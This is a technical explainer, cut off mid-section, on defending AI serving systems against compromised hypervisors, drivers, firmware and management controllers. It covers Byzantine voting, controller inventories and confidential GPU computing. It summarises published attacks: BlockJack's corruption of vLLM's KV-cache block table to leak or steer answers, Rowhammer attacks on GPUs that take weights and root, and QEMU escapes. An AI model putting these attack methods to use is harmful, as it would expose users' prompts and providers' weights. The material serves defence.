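# Protecting AI serving systems from a compromised low-level controller

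## The privileged software under an AI model, and what its compromise means

An AI serving system is the set of machines and programs that runs a trained model and answers users' requests. The model's arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are processors built for large parallel computations, usually graphics processors (GPUs). A stack of software beneath the model decides which programs may use which memory, devices and processors. Software with that power, such as a hypervisor, accelerator driver, firmware or cluster manager, is called a low-level controller. Only a controller can perform privileged operations, such as mapping memory, assigning a device, loading firmware or resetting a processor.

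Every security claim about an AI model depends on the privileged software beneath it. A claim's trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. The term comes from evaluation criteria of the US Department of Defense. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for the part that checks each access: it must resist tampering, programs must be unable to bypass it, and it must be small enough to check completely. The size requirement is the hardest to meet. *Behind the Last Line of Defense* (Gouveia, Völp and Esteves-Verissimo, 2020) cites studies that estimate 1 to 16 undetected bugs per 1,000 lines of well-tested software. At that rate, a 10,000-line controller would go into service with 10 to 160 undetected bugs.

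### The path of one request

When a user sends a prompt to a model hosted in a large deployment, cluster-level software handles it first. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes an Alibaba engine in which a frontend sends the prompt's length and some cache keys to a master, which chooses the workers that will run the model. The frontend then sends the prompt directly to those workers as tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model takes as input, so the prompt never passes through the master. Every layer below has the same division between a control path, which configures the system, and a data path, which carries prompts, weights and model computations.

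On the chosen server, the request reaches the serving engine. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes one widely used engine. An API server process receives the request and turns its text into tokens. An engine core process schedules the work and manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. One worker process per GPU loads the weights and runs the model. With four GPUs, the engine runs six processes, and the operating system's kernel isolates them and gives each its own memory.

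A worker uses the GPU through the accelerator driver, half of which runs inside the worker's own process and half in the kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how the worker's half submits commands. That half writes the commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and writes an identifier to a "doorbell" register on the GPU, which then fetches and executes the commands. The kernel takes no part in these steps. Its half of the driver has already mapped the doorbell into the worker's memory and, as *VUDA* (2026) shows, created the command channels and added them to the list from which the GPU schedules work. The GPU also has its own controller, firmware on a small on-board processor that handles initialization and resource management. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap,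 and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), this processor communicates only with the kernel half of the driver.

A customer who rents a virtual machine has one more layer underneath, the hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share a server. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine on the processor and regains control to handle events such as page faults and certain device accesses. This cycle repeats millions of times per second, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). Operators typically pass a whole accelerator through to the virtual machine, whose driver then controls the hardware directly. On Linux, the kernel's *VFIO* framework does this, and its documentation gives lower latency and higher bandwidth as the reasons.

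After its last command, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed memory address. A worker reads that value as the signal that all the earlier commands have finished. The new token then passes through the engine core and the API server to the user, and the model runs again to produce the next one.

Very little privileged software runs while the model generates tokens, but the kernel driver can still be used to intercept the GPU's commands. To record those commands for measurement, Yan and colleagues modified the kernel half of the driver so that the worker's doorbell led to an ordinary page of memory. Each time the worker rang it, their code paused the process, copied the complete batch of commands, and forwarded the signal to the real register. An attacker who controlled the kernel driver could presumably do the same, and could change the commands before forwarding them.

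### Page tables and the IOMMU

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses by looking them up in a page table. The table also records whether the program may read or write at each address. Two programs cannot access each other's memory because their tables point to different physical pages.

Virtual machines need a second address translation. The guest operating system's tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's nested page tables translate that into the actual physical address. Although the guest can change its own tables, it cannot access a page that the hypervisor's tables don't map.

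These tables govern the processor's own accesses. Devices can also read and write memory without involving the processor, through direct memory access (DMA), which the Linux kernel documentation ranks as the greatest risk to a system's integrity. The IOMMU, a unit between the devices and memory, controls these accesses. According to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025), the IOMMU on AMD processors intercepts a device's access, finds the device's domain, and uses that domain's own page tables to determine whether to permit the access and where in memory it should go.

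The IOMMU cannot always isolate devices from each other. Some sit behind a bridge that makes all their traffic appear to come from the bridge itself, and some can exchange data without going through the IOMMU. Linux therefore treats such devices as one group with one owner, so two accelerators in the same group have to go to the same customer.

Both mechanisms enforce whatever their tables contain, and a controller writes those tables. Gouveia and colleagues point out that any kernel that can edit page tables can map any resource in the machine and then use it. An attacker who controls the kernel doesn't need to break the hardware, which keeps checking every access correctly, but against tables the attacker has changed. Adding a software layer beneath the kernel to supervise the edits only moves the problem, because that layer becomes the single point of failure.

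### Two customers and a hostile hypervisor

In this example, a server with eight accelerators hosts two customers' models. Customer A's virtual machine has four accelerators, and customer B's has the other four. An attacker controls the hypervisor. The hardware is realistic. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on a host with two AMD processors and eight 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPUs, although they passed only one GPU through to a virtual machine.

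In a conventional system of this kind, the attacker can already add customer A's pages to his own tables and read the prompts in them. He can also edit the IOMMU's tables so that one of B's accelerators reads and writes A's memory. Asad and colleagues add that a hypervisor can pause, copy or migrate a virtual machine at will and control the devices it uses.

The threat model behind the example assumes that the attacker completely controls one software layer and can run any code there with all of that layer's privileges. It also assumes that the other layers contain no attacker code and that the hardware works as designed, except possibly for a defect whose effects stay inside one processor core, such as a hidden trapdoor. The model excludes defects that bring down the whole chip, physical tampering, and side channels, which leak information through timing or shared caches.

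A layer can be sound in this sense and still be unsafe. Even if customer A's operating system has no bugs, the hypervisor can rewrite it in memory. Safety depends on the containment domain, the set of resources an attacker can reach by compromising one component. For an ordinary hypervisor, that is the entire server.

### Three different losses

The attacker can violate secrecy by learning prompts, answers or weights. The attacker can also violate correctness by causing users to receive something other than what the model would have produced from their input, or availability by preventing them from receiving any answer.

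An attack on the serving engine vLLM demonstrates the first two. vLLM finds each request's stored results through a block table, which does for the KV cache what a page table does for memory. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) corrupted single entries in this table. Changing an entry of the attacker's request made the model read the victim's context and reveal parts of it in its reply to the attacker. Changing an entry of the victim's request let text supplied by the attacker steer the victim's answer. The paper tested the second attack on 248 medical scenarios with seven models. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the originals while still appearing to fit the patient's question, so a patient would have had little reason to suspect them.

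Wang and colleagues assumed no control of the hypervisor. They demonstrated both variants with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows over and over. A hostile hypervisor would not need it. One version of vLLM keeps the master copy of the block table in the host's main memory, where an ordinary hypervisor can simply write the entry it wants. vLLM's developers have proposed a patch that validates the table's assignments, but a hypervisor that can rewrite the table can rewrite the check too. (Both of these last points are inferences from what a hypervisor can do. The experiments did not cover them.)

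Availability needs no ingenuity at all, since the hypervisor can just stop running the virtual machine.

### Isolation and replication

One of the two kinds of remedy is isolation, which puts data or powers out of the controller's reach. Its best-known form is confidential computing, which runs the customer's software in a trusted execution environment, an area that hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including its hypervisor. Confidential computing aims to preserve secrecy and correctness but does not protect availability, which Asad et al. and Gu et al. both place outside its guarantees.

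Replication keeps the same powers but divides them among several controllers, called replicas, which independently decide on each privileged operation. The operation takes effect only if a set number of replicas, called a quorum, make matching decisions. This protects correctness and availability, because one compromised replica can't force a harmful operation through or block a legitimate one. It protects secrecy less, because although that replica can't give itself new access to customer A's memory, it can still leak anything it could already read.

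The replicas vote on operations such as "assign accelerator 5 to customer B", not on the model's answers, so voting does not catch a fault inside customer A's own software. The tables must be writable only through the vote, because a replica that can write to them directly can bypass it. Midir, a design by Gouveia and colleagues, enforces this restriction in hardware. They designed it for general manycore chips and tested it on a small prototype, so applying it to AI accelerators is an extrapolation.

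### How many replicas

A compromised replica can do anything, including send conflicting messages to different replicas. This is called a Byzantine fault. The fault threshold *f* is the largest number of compromised replicas that a design tolerates. Two requirements determine the number of replicas *n* and the quorum *q*.

First, the system must make progress even when all *f* compromised replicas stay silent, so the quorum size *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Second, two conflicting operations must never both obtain a quorum. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* members. A correct replica supports only one of two conflicting operations, so a conflict is impossible if the overlap always includes a correct replica. Up to *f* members of the overlap may be compromised, so this requires 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1. Substituting the largest allowed quorum, *q* = *n* − *f*, gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, and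 at that minimum the quorum is 2*f* + 1.

For *f* = 1, this means four replicas and quorums of three. Any two quorums share at least two replicas, at most one of which can be compromised.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment*, show how a system of three replicas, X, Y and Z, fails when X is compromised. X proposes to Y that accelerator 5 go to customer A, proposes to Z that it go to customer B, and sends each a vote for the proposal it received. Y and Z each add their own vote, count two out of three, and carry out different assignments. Waiting for each other's votes would not help, because messages can arrive arbitrarily late and neither can tell a slow replica from a dead one.

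A small trusted component in each replica can prevent the trouble by stopping X from voting both ways. The component keeps a counter that the rest of the replica's software cannot tamper with. It signs each outgoing message together with the next number and never reuses a number. If X uses number 7 for its message to Y, it cannot sign a different message 7 for Z. It could send Z the conflicting proposal as number 8, but correct replicas reject a message that skips a number, so Z keeps waiting for 7.

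Any two quorums now need to share only one replica, which may be compromised. Each quorum must still contain at least one correct replica, so *q* = *f* + 1, and the system needs *n* = 2*f* + 1 replicas to make progress when *f* are silent.

| Design | Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums | For *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Byzantine agreement | 3*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 | *f* + 1 | 4 replicas, quorum 3, overlap 2 |
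| With a trusted counter | 2*f* + 1 | *f* + 1 | 1 | 3 replicas, quorum 2, overlap 1 |

A trusted counter also reduces the number of messages. *DuoBFT* (2020) compares PBFT, a standard protocol without trusted hardware, with MinBFT, which uses such a counter. For *f* = 1, PBFT needs one more replica and one more round of communication than MinBFT.

The saving depends on details of the counter that are easy to get wrong. The counter must keep its value through a restart, or an attacker could set it back and use number 7 twice. Recipients must also know in advance which counter belongs to which sender. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) points out that a compromised leader with two counters could use each to sign a different message numbered 7, then send the two messages to different replicas. It criticizes two published protocols for not making clear how recipients know which counter belongs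 to which sender.

Fitting the trusted component to only some of the replicas is also not enough. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if *m* of *n* replicas have a trusted component, the number of compromised replicas must stay below the larger of *n*/3 and *m*/2. With three replicas and two components, both figures equal 1, so the system cannot tolerate any compromised replicas. Adding the third component raises *m*/2 to 1.5, which lets the system tolerate one.

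## Listing the controllers and what each one can do

Anyone who wants to confine a takeover first needs an inventory of the server's controllers, because isolation and voting protect only against the controllers that their designer took into account. On the server with eight accelerators, replicas that vote on every page-table change would achieve little if the operators had forgotten the small management computer on the server's board, which can typically install new firmware beneath all the replicas.

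### How to build the inventory

A component belongs in the inventory if it can change access rights, load code into another component, reset hardware, or move workloads between machines.

An operator can find controllers more reliably by starting from the resources than by tracing a user's request through the stack, which misses controllers that sit idle while the model serves requests. For each block of memory, accelerator, network card and link, the operator identifies which software can reconfigure it, then what can replace or reconfigure that software, and continues until reaching a person with a password or a key.

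The operator then records what a compromise of each component exposes. An attacker who controls component X also gains component Y if X can rewrite Y's code or settings, if X holds a credential that Y accepts, or if Y acts on data from X without checking it. The attacker can then repeat the step from Y. If D(X) is the set of resources that X controls directly, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the components that X's compromise hands over, the containment domain R(X) is:

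R(X) = D(X) ∪ R(Y₁) ∪ R(Y₂) ∪ …

Suppose a management computer directly controls only a server's power supply, but can log in to another controller that installs firmware on the accelerators. The management computer's containment domain then includes the accelerators and all the data in them.

Finally, each controller needs a candidate remedy. The operator can keep a controller from reading data it doesn't need, for example by encrypting that data. If a controller holds several powers that don't have to be together, the operator can split them among separate components. Voting suits an operation that the system needs but that would do serious harm if a single compromised controller ordered it.

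### The inventory for the eight-accelerator server

On Linux, a hypervisor often combines a kernel part such as KVM, which maintains the page tables, with an ordinary process such as QEMU, which emulates devices for one virtual machine. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets operators turn the server on or off, reset it and update it remotely, even when its main processors are off. NVIDIA's HGX servers, which carry eight GPUs on one board, also have an HGX Management Controller (HMC) for that board. Data-processing cards are network cards with their own processors and software. An interconnect manager configures the links among accelerators or servers, and a cluster scheduler chooses which server runs each workload.

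Customers A and B each have one virtual machine with four accelerators, as before.

| Controller | Privileged operations | Reach of a compromise | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, kernel part | Edit nested page tables and IOMMU tables; run and pause virtual machines | Both customers' memory and all eight accelerators | Exclude from prompts and weights; vote on table changes |
| Hypervisor, device process (one per virtual machine) | Imitate devices; read and write that virtual machine's memory | One customer's memory, and more if the process has wide privileges on the host | Exclude from prompts and weights; split off host privileges |
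| Accelerator's kernel driver (one copy per virtual machine) | Create accelerator page tables and command channels | One customer's virtual machine and its four accelerators | Split page-table changes from the rest of the driver |
| On-device firmware | Initialize and configure one accelerator | That accelerator's memory, and any driver that trusts its messages | Vote on firmware loads |
| Boot firmware | Turn the IOMMU on or off; load the hypervisor | The whole server | Vote on changes to code and settings |
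| BMC and HMC | Switch power; reset hardware; update firmware | The whole server, through the firmware they can install | Split their credentials; vote on resets and firmware loads |
| Network and data-processing cards | Direct traffic; access memory by DMA | Both customers' traffic, and any memory the IOMMU opens to the card | Exclude by encrypting the traffic |
| Interconnect manager | Decide which accelerators or servers can exchange data | Every machine on the links it manages | Vote on changes to connections |
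| Cluster scheduler | Start, stop and move workloads | Every workload in the cluster | Exclude from prompts; vote on placement |
| Serving engine (one per customer) | Load weights; assign KV cache blocks | That customer's prompts, answers and weights | Split into separate engines for separate groups of users |

The reach column is based on what each component can do, not on an attack on this server. The remedies are proposals, and each "vote" in the table is extrapolated from Midir's prototype.

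An inventory applies to only one configuration. The driver's reach is small here because each virtual machine has its own copy. If both customers used containers, which share one operating system, they would also share one driver, and compromising it would expose all eight accelerators. The scheduler's reach is wider than its access to machines suggests, because it could move customer A's workload to a server the attacker already controls.

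### From a virtual machine to its hypervisor

A customer who controls only a virtual machine can sometimes take over the hypervisor beneath it. In *Breaking Isolation*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025) exploited all 15 of the known flaws they tried, 13 in QEMU and 2 in VirtualBox. Their attacker starts with full control of a virtual machine, as cloud customers generally have, and a flaw that lets the virtual machine corrupt an address in the hypervisor's memory. The attacker then runs their own code inside the hypervisor's process.

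Flaws of this type are fairly common. The paper counts 134 published QEMU vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2024, of which 32 could corrupt an address. Some of those are not usable because the attacker cannot choose the corrupted value. The team timed five flaws and found that turning a known way of triggering the flaw into an exploit took about 15 to 19 minutes on average, including a small manual adjustment, so an operator who postpones a published patch can't count on the exploit being hard to write.

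Vendors had already patched all 15 flaws. Pan and colleagues also propose a more general fix, a hardware barrier that would let the host access a virtual machine's memory only through dedicated instructions. Confidential virtual machines already restrict the host in a similar way, but they still share some unencrypted pages with it.

The experiments covered the hypervisor's user process. The paper leaves open whether KVM, the kernel part, has the same weakness, which is a good reason to give the two parts separate rows. How far an attacker can get from the user process into the rest of the server depends on the privileges the operator gave the process.

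### From a GPU program to the driver and the host

The accelerator's driver deals with both programs and the device, and the device can be the more dangerous of the two. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. The program used Rowhammer, the bit-flipping technique from the attack on vLLM, to gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. The team used this access to copy secret keys and language-model weights. They also changed one branch in a library's machine code, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%.

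The program then gained root (full administrative control) on the host, even though the IOMMU was turned on. The IOMMU confined the GPU to memory that the driver shared with it, but the driver used what the GPU wrote there without checking it. This is the case in the inventory procedure where Y acts on unchecked data from X, and an inventory that recorded only page tables and passwords would miss it.

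To block the last step, the team proposes a driver that checks everything from the GPU before using it. To protect the GPU's own memory, they suggest keeping page tables away from users' data or attaching authentication codes that reveal tampering. They told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

*GPUBreach* assumed that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the memory can correct one flipped bit and detect two. On these GPUs, it reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by about 6%, and the team found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on as the main defence.

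*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several researchers with the earlier paper, soon undermined that advice. Its attack induced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same GPU model with ECC off, compared with 45 for *GPUBreach*. With ECC on, the new attack still gave an unprivileged program root access, and it crashed the GPU about once an hour. Recovery on cloud systems takes up to 20 minutes, according to the paper, so a persistent attacker could keep a GPU out of service for about a quarter of the time.

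In new guidance published in August 2026, NVIDIA advised operators to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation and said that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing. NVIDIA also maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from GPU to host. It is plausible that an IOMMU limits this route, but *GPUThor* assumes an enabled IOMMU, and *GPUBreach* demonstrated root access despite one. An operator shouldn't rely on the IOMMU to stop this attack while the driver trusts the GPU's data.

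Leaving the IOMMU off is certainly worse. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reproduces a report on two related attacks that gain access to the host's memory only when the IOMMU is disabled, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to the report. The BIOS, the server's boot firmware, has its own row in the table because of this setting.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the example server. Its H100 GPUs use a different type of memory, on which the *GPUBreach* team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack, although NVIDIA's notice includes the H100's generation among those that may be affected. The step from GPU to host depends less on the GPU model. The team reproduced it on two other GPUs by simulating the bit flips, and it worked across a wide range of driver versions. On the example server, however, the driver runs inside the customer's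 virtual machine, so the attacker would presumably gain root only in that virtual machine, and the hypervisor would still separate the attacker from customer B.

Drivers also have ordinary software bugs. The worst of those that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, CVE-2026-24187, allows code execution and higher privileges, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) rates all 15 flaws it covers from the same round of fixes as low severity and lists them as requiring local access. On a shared server, every customer who runs a program has local access, so the access an attacker needs is more useful in an inventory than a general severity score.

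According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, the flaw affects the ordinary Linux driver, the driver for virtual machines, and the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the hypervisor's side and shares one GPU among several virtual machines. On a server that divides its GPUs this way, the flaw affects controllers on both the customer's side and the host's. A new driver version fixes it. OSG (2026) advised operators in May to update shared systems first and warned that some updates might require a reboot.

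### Container tools and serving engines

Many clusters run customers' software in containers, and need extra tools to give those containers access to GPUs. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists two 2025 flaws in NVIDIA's tools, CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267. The fixes are version 1.17.8 of the Container Toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs and manages GPU software across a Kubernetes cluster. A tool that prepares a container has to use the host's privileges before the container starts, so a customer who supplies the container could presumably use a flaw in the tool to reach the host and every other container on it.

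These tools are easy to leave out because a diagram of a running service shows the container and the driver but not the program that connected them. On the example server, they would run inside each customer's virtual machine, if at all, and would have no access to anything outside it.

A serving engine has less power over hardware, but anyone who can send it a request has some access to it. The attack on vLLM's block table showed what a corrupted engine can do to its users' prompts and answers. Other engines need patches too. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators to update any version of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server older than 26.05 (*NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)*). Each customer on the example server has a separate engine, so a compromise of A's engine exposes A's users to one another but does not by itself expose B's users.

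### Management paths that inventories omit

The network card runs privileged firmware as well as carrying traffic. A hypervisor can divide a card into virtual functions, which behave like separate cards, and give one to each virtual machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField cards that may let a local user with access to a virtual function execute code on the card itself. If customers A and B share the card, A could then reach B's traffic without compromising the hypervisor.

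The fix is new firmware. For a flaw with the same description, Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) lists all versions of BlueField's general release before 46.3008 as affected. An operator who updates the server's operating system but has no row for the card in the controller list could easily miss the firmware update.

A list of controllers is also likely to omit monitoring software, since few people would think of it as a controller. The July 2026 fixes in AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) cover DCGM Exporter, a program that collects measurements from GPUs. If DCGM Exporter runs with administrative privileges on every server, compromising it could give an attacker the same powers as compromising a controller.

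Network switches also have operating systems, such as NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports one high-severity flaw in it that lets a user gain higher privileges and another that allows code execution. An attacker who controls a switch can at least delay or drop the traffic that crosses it.

The interconnect manager above the switches can affect more machines than they can. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) configures the high-speed network that joins servers in a cluster. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) describes a flaw in its web interface that might let someone on an adjacent network execute code and gain higher privileges. The entry's description refers to an authenticated user, but its score assumes that the attacker needs no privileges. Until this is resolved, it is safer to assume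 that an attacker doesn't need an account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) recommended that operators apply the available updates.

Flaws are sometimes disclosed without any known attack. When NVIDIA patched its BlueField, ConnectX, DGX and HGX products in September 2025, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* said there were no reports of ongoing attacks. Still, the disclosures show that designers cannot assume these components are secure just because customers never log in to them.

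### Separate controllers that fall together

An inventory can list every controller and still overstate how many are independent. On an HGX server, the BMC and the HMC are separate controllers, but an attacker who controls the first may be able to take over the second. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in eight-GPU servers of the H100's generation that may give an administrator of the BMC administrator access to the HMC. From there the attacker may run code, read or alter data, and stop the system. On a server with this flaw, requiring both controllers to approve a reset or a firmware update might not stop an attacker who has administrator access to the BMC.

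If the operator had made these two controllers replicas in a group of three, with a quorum of two and a fault threshold of one, an attacker who took over the BMC would also control the HMC's vote and could approve any operation alone. The group would therefore fail to tolerate even the single compromise it was designed for.

heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* gives the fix as an update of the HGX software. The disclosure also covered the GPU's own firmware, in which, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025030619* (2025), a flaw allowed an administrator to cause a denial of service. The weakness between the management controllers was not confined to one generation of hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same path from BMC to HMC in NVIDIA's newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

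A shared credential has the same effect even when the controllers aren't connected to each other. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* describes a flaw in which the program contained a fixed cryptographic key. Someone with local access but no account might use the flaw to obtain confidential information and higher privileges, although the attack is complex. A fixed key is normally identical in every copy of a release, so two UFM installations that an operator set up as independent replicas could share a secret that the operator never issued and might not know about.

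The operator can catch such cases by checking each pair of controllers in the inventory for any one account, key, password store or update server that gives control of both. If there is one, the two controllers count as one replica in any vote. The BMC and the HMC on the example server share a row for this reason, and should keep sharing it until the operator has installed the update and given each its own credentials.

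## Keeping data and weights out of the host controller's reach

The inventory's proposal is to keep the hypervisor from accessing prompts and weights. Confidential computing does this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, allocates processor time and memory, and passes network traffic in and out.

AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and Arm's CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) all protect whole virtual machines this way. According to Asad and colleagues, such designs differ mostly in naming and the details of their firmware interfaces. The steps below follow AMD's version, which Gu and colleagues used for their GPU experiments.

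### From launch to the first prompt

When a customer starts a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor requests the launch, but the AMD Secure Processor carries it out. This small, separate controller on the processor chip generates a random encryption key for that virtual machine alone. An engine in the memory controller then encrypts data the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. Asad and colleagues explain that the key never leaves the Secure Processor in readable form, so an attacker with full control of the main processor cores cannot extract it. The hardware also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever control returns to the hypervisor.

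Encryption alone would not protect the integrity of a guest's memory. Even without being able to read a page, the hypervisor could replace it with an older encrypted copy, or edit the nested page tables so that two guest addresses mapped to the same page. SEV-SNP therefore adds a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each physical page. The hypervisor still writes the nested page tables, but the hardware also checks memory accesses against the Reverse Map Table, and a substituted, replayed or remapped page causes a fault that the guest can catch.

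During the launch, the Secure Processor also computes a cryptographic hash of the virtual machine's initial image. It puts this hash, called the measurement, in an attestation report and signs the report with a key derived from fuses that AMD set during manufacturing. Customer A can check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the measurement with the hash of the image A intended to run.

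The GPU must be verified separately. On an H100, a security processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the main firmware before running it. The driver inside A's virtual machine then establishes a shared secret with that firmware, and both derive 44 separate keys from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU. Next, a program in the virtual machine retrieves a chain of five certificates that links the GPU to NVIDIA. It replaces the top certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with NVIDIA's list of permitted values. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU accept work.

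Customer A's weights have remained encrypted in storage until now. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for releasing their key:

1. The protected program opens an encrypted connection to a key service, with the untrusted host relaying the messages.
2. It sends an attestation report that contains a newly generated public key.
3. The key service verifies the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.
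4. The program decrypts the weights' key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The host handles every message but cannot decrypt the reply because it lacks the private key. A user can protect prompts in the same way by checking the report, then encrypting each prompt so that only the protected program can read it. If the provider's frontend decrypts the prompts instead, as in an ordinary web service, the provider can read them no matter how well it protects the later stages.

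The inventory should include the key service. If it runs in the model owner's account with the same cloud provider, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two alternatives. The owner can run the service on a separate machine, which adds a network connection and a difficult piece of software to secure. The owner can also run it inside the protected environment, which keeps the key there but makes permanent storage harder. They also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load weights.

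Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe. A report on an image with a backdoor would still be valid, so the parties must also audit the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it. With a reproducible build, each party can check this by compiling the code independently and comparing the result.

The weights and prompts still have to reach the GPU, which cannot access the virtual machine's private memory. In NVIDIA's design, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an ordinary region of memory that both sides can reach. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, checks it for changes and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. Both sides keep a counter and use it in the encryption, so the check fails if the hypervisor replays an old message.

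### What a hostile hypervisor can still do

The hypervisor can stop A's virtual machine or give it too little memory or network capacity to be useful. Asad and colleagues treat SEV-SNP's inability to protect availability as a permanent limit, since no encryption can keep a machine running against someone who controls its power. They advise customers to get availability from redundancy, several cloud providers and service agreements.

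The hypervisor can also disturb a running guest without reading it, because the hypervisor decides when interrupts arrive and can inject its own. Gu and colleagues cite two attacks from 2024, WeSee and Heckler, that used malicious interrupts to break protected virtual machines. In all, they cite eight works on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX. Vendors fix such flaws through firmware and microcode updates, so customers should withhold their keys from a server whose attestation report shows an outdated version.

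Side channels such as shared caches and branch predictors remain even when every protection mechanism works as intended. On older processors, the hypervisor can read the encrypted memory and infer patterns from it because the encryption is deterministic. Newer AMD processors can hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor, but only if the feature is enabled. On an AI server, the hypervisor would presumably also see when requests arrive and how much traffic each one produces.

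Finally, encryption doesn't fix bugs in the guest virtual machine's software. The hypervisor supplies the guest's network traffic and devices, and malicious input through either can exploit a bug in the guest's kernel.

### ACAI's rules for attaching an accelerator

Staging buffers add work to each transfer. In the Arm version that *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) analyses, a transfer takes three copies and four encryption steps, two of them in software. The paper's own design lets a protected virtual machine and an accelerator share memory directly, which cuts this to one copy and two encryption steps in hardware.

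Arm's CCA divides physical memory into four "worlds". The hypervisor runs in the normal world, and protected virtual machines, called realms, run in the realm world. A trusted monitor keeps a table of which world owns each block of memory, and the hardware checks memory accesses against that table. A second trusted program, the realm management monitor, keeps the realms apart. By default, CCA treats an external accelerator as part of the normal world, so the accelerator cannot reach a realm's memory.

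ACAI puts the shared region in normal memory, where the accelerator can reach it, but uses different tables for processor cores and for devices. The cores' table closes the region to the hypervisor, while the devices' table leaves it open. Arm's version of the IOMMU then restricts each accelerator to its own part. Five invariants, which are rules that must hold at all times, make this safe:

- **Identity:** after attestation, each accelerator has a unique identity that an attacker cannot forge. Otherwise the hypervisor could attach a fake accelerator that it emulates in software.
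- **Exclusive ownership:** each accelerator belongs to only one realm.
- **Owner binding:** the realm's tables and the accelerator's tables lead to the same physical memory. Otherwise the accelerator could take its input from a page that the attacker had prepared.
- **One-to-one mapping:** across all realms, only one guest address leads to a given physical address. This rules out the page sharing that hypervisors use to save memory.
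- **No overlap:** only one accelerator has a valid entry for any physical address in the protected region.

The last rule applies even when two accelerators have the same owner, so customer A's four accelerators would each need a separate region.

ACAI ran on a public Arm simulator because no production processor supported CCA at the time, so its speed on real machines is only an estimate. It does show that software can enforce the invariants with an existing GPU and FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) and no new hardware. ACAI does not protect against a hypervisor that denies service. It also moves trust to the two monitors, and a bug in either one could expose every realm on the server. The invariants are useful beyond Arm. A replica that votes on "assign accelerator 5 to customer B" needs a precise test for whether the assignment is harmful, and the invariants could provide it.

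### What Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the H100 generation of GPUs and has published few technical details about it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting calls to the closed parts, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They wanted to know whether data moving between a protected virtual machine and its GPU stays secret and unaltered when an attacker controls the host.

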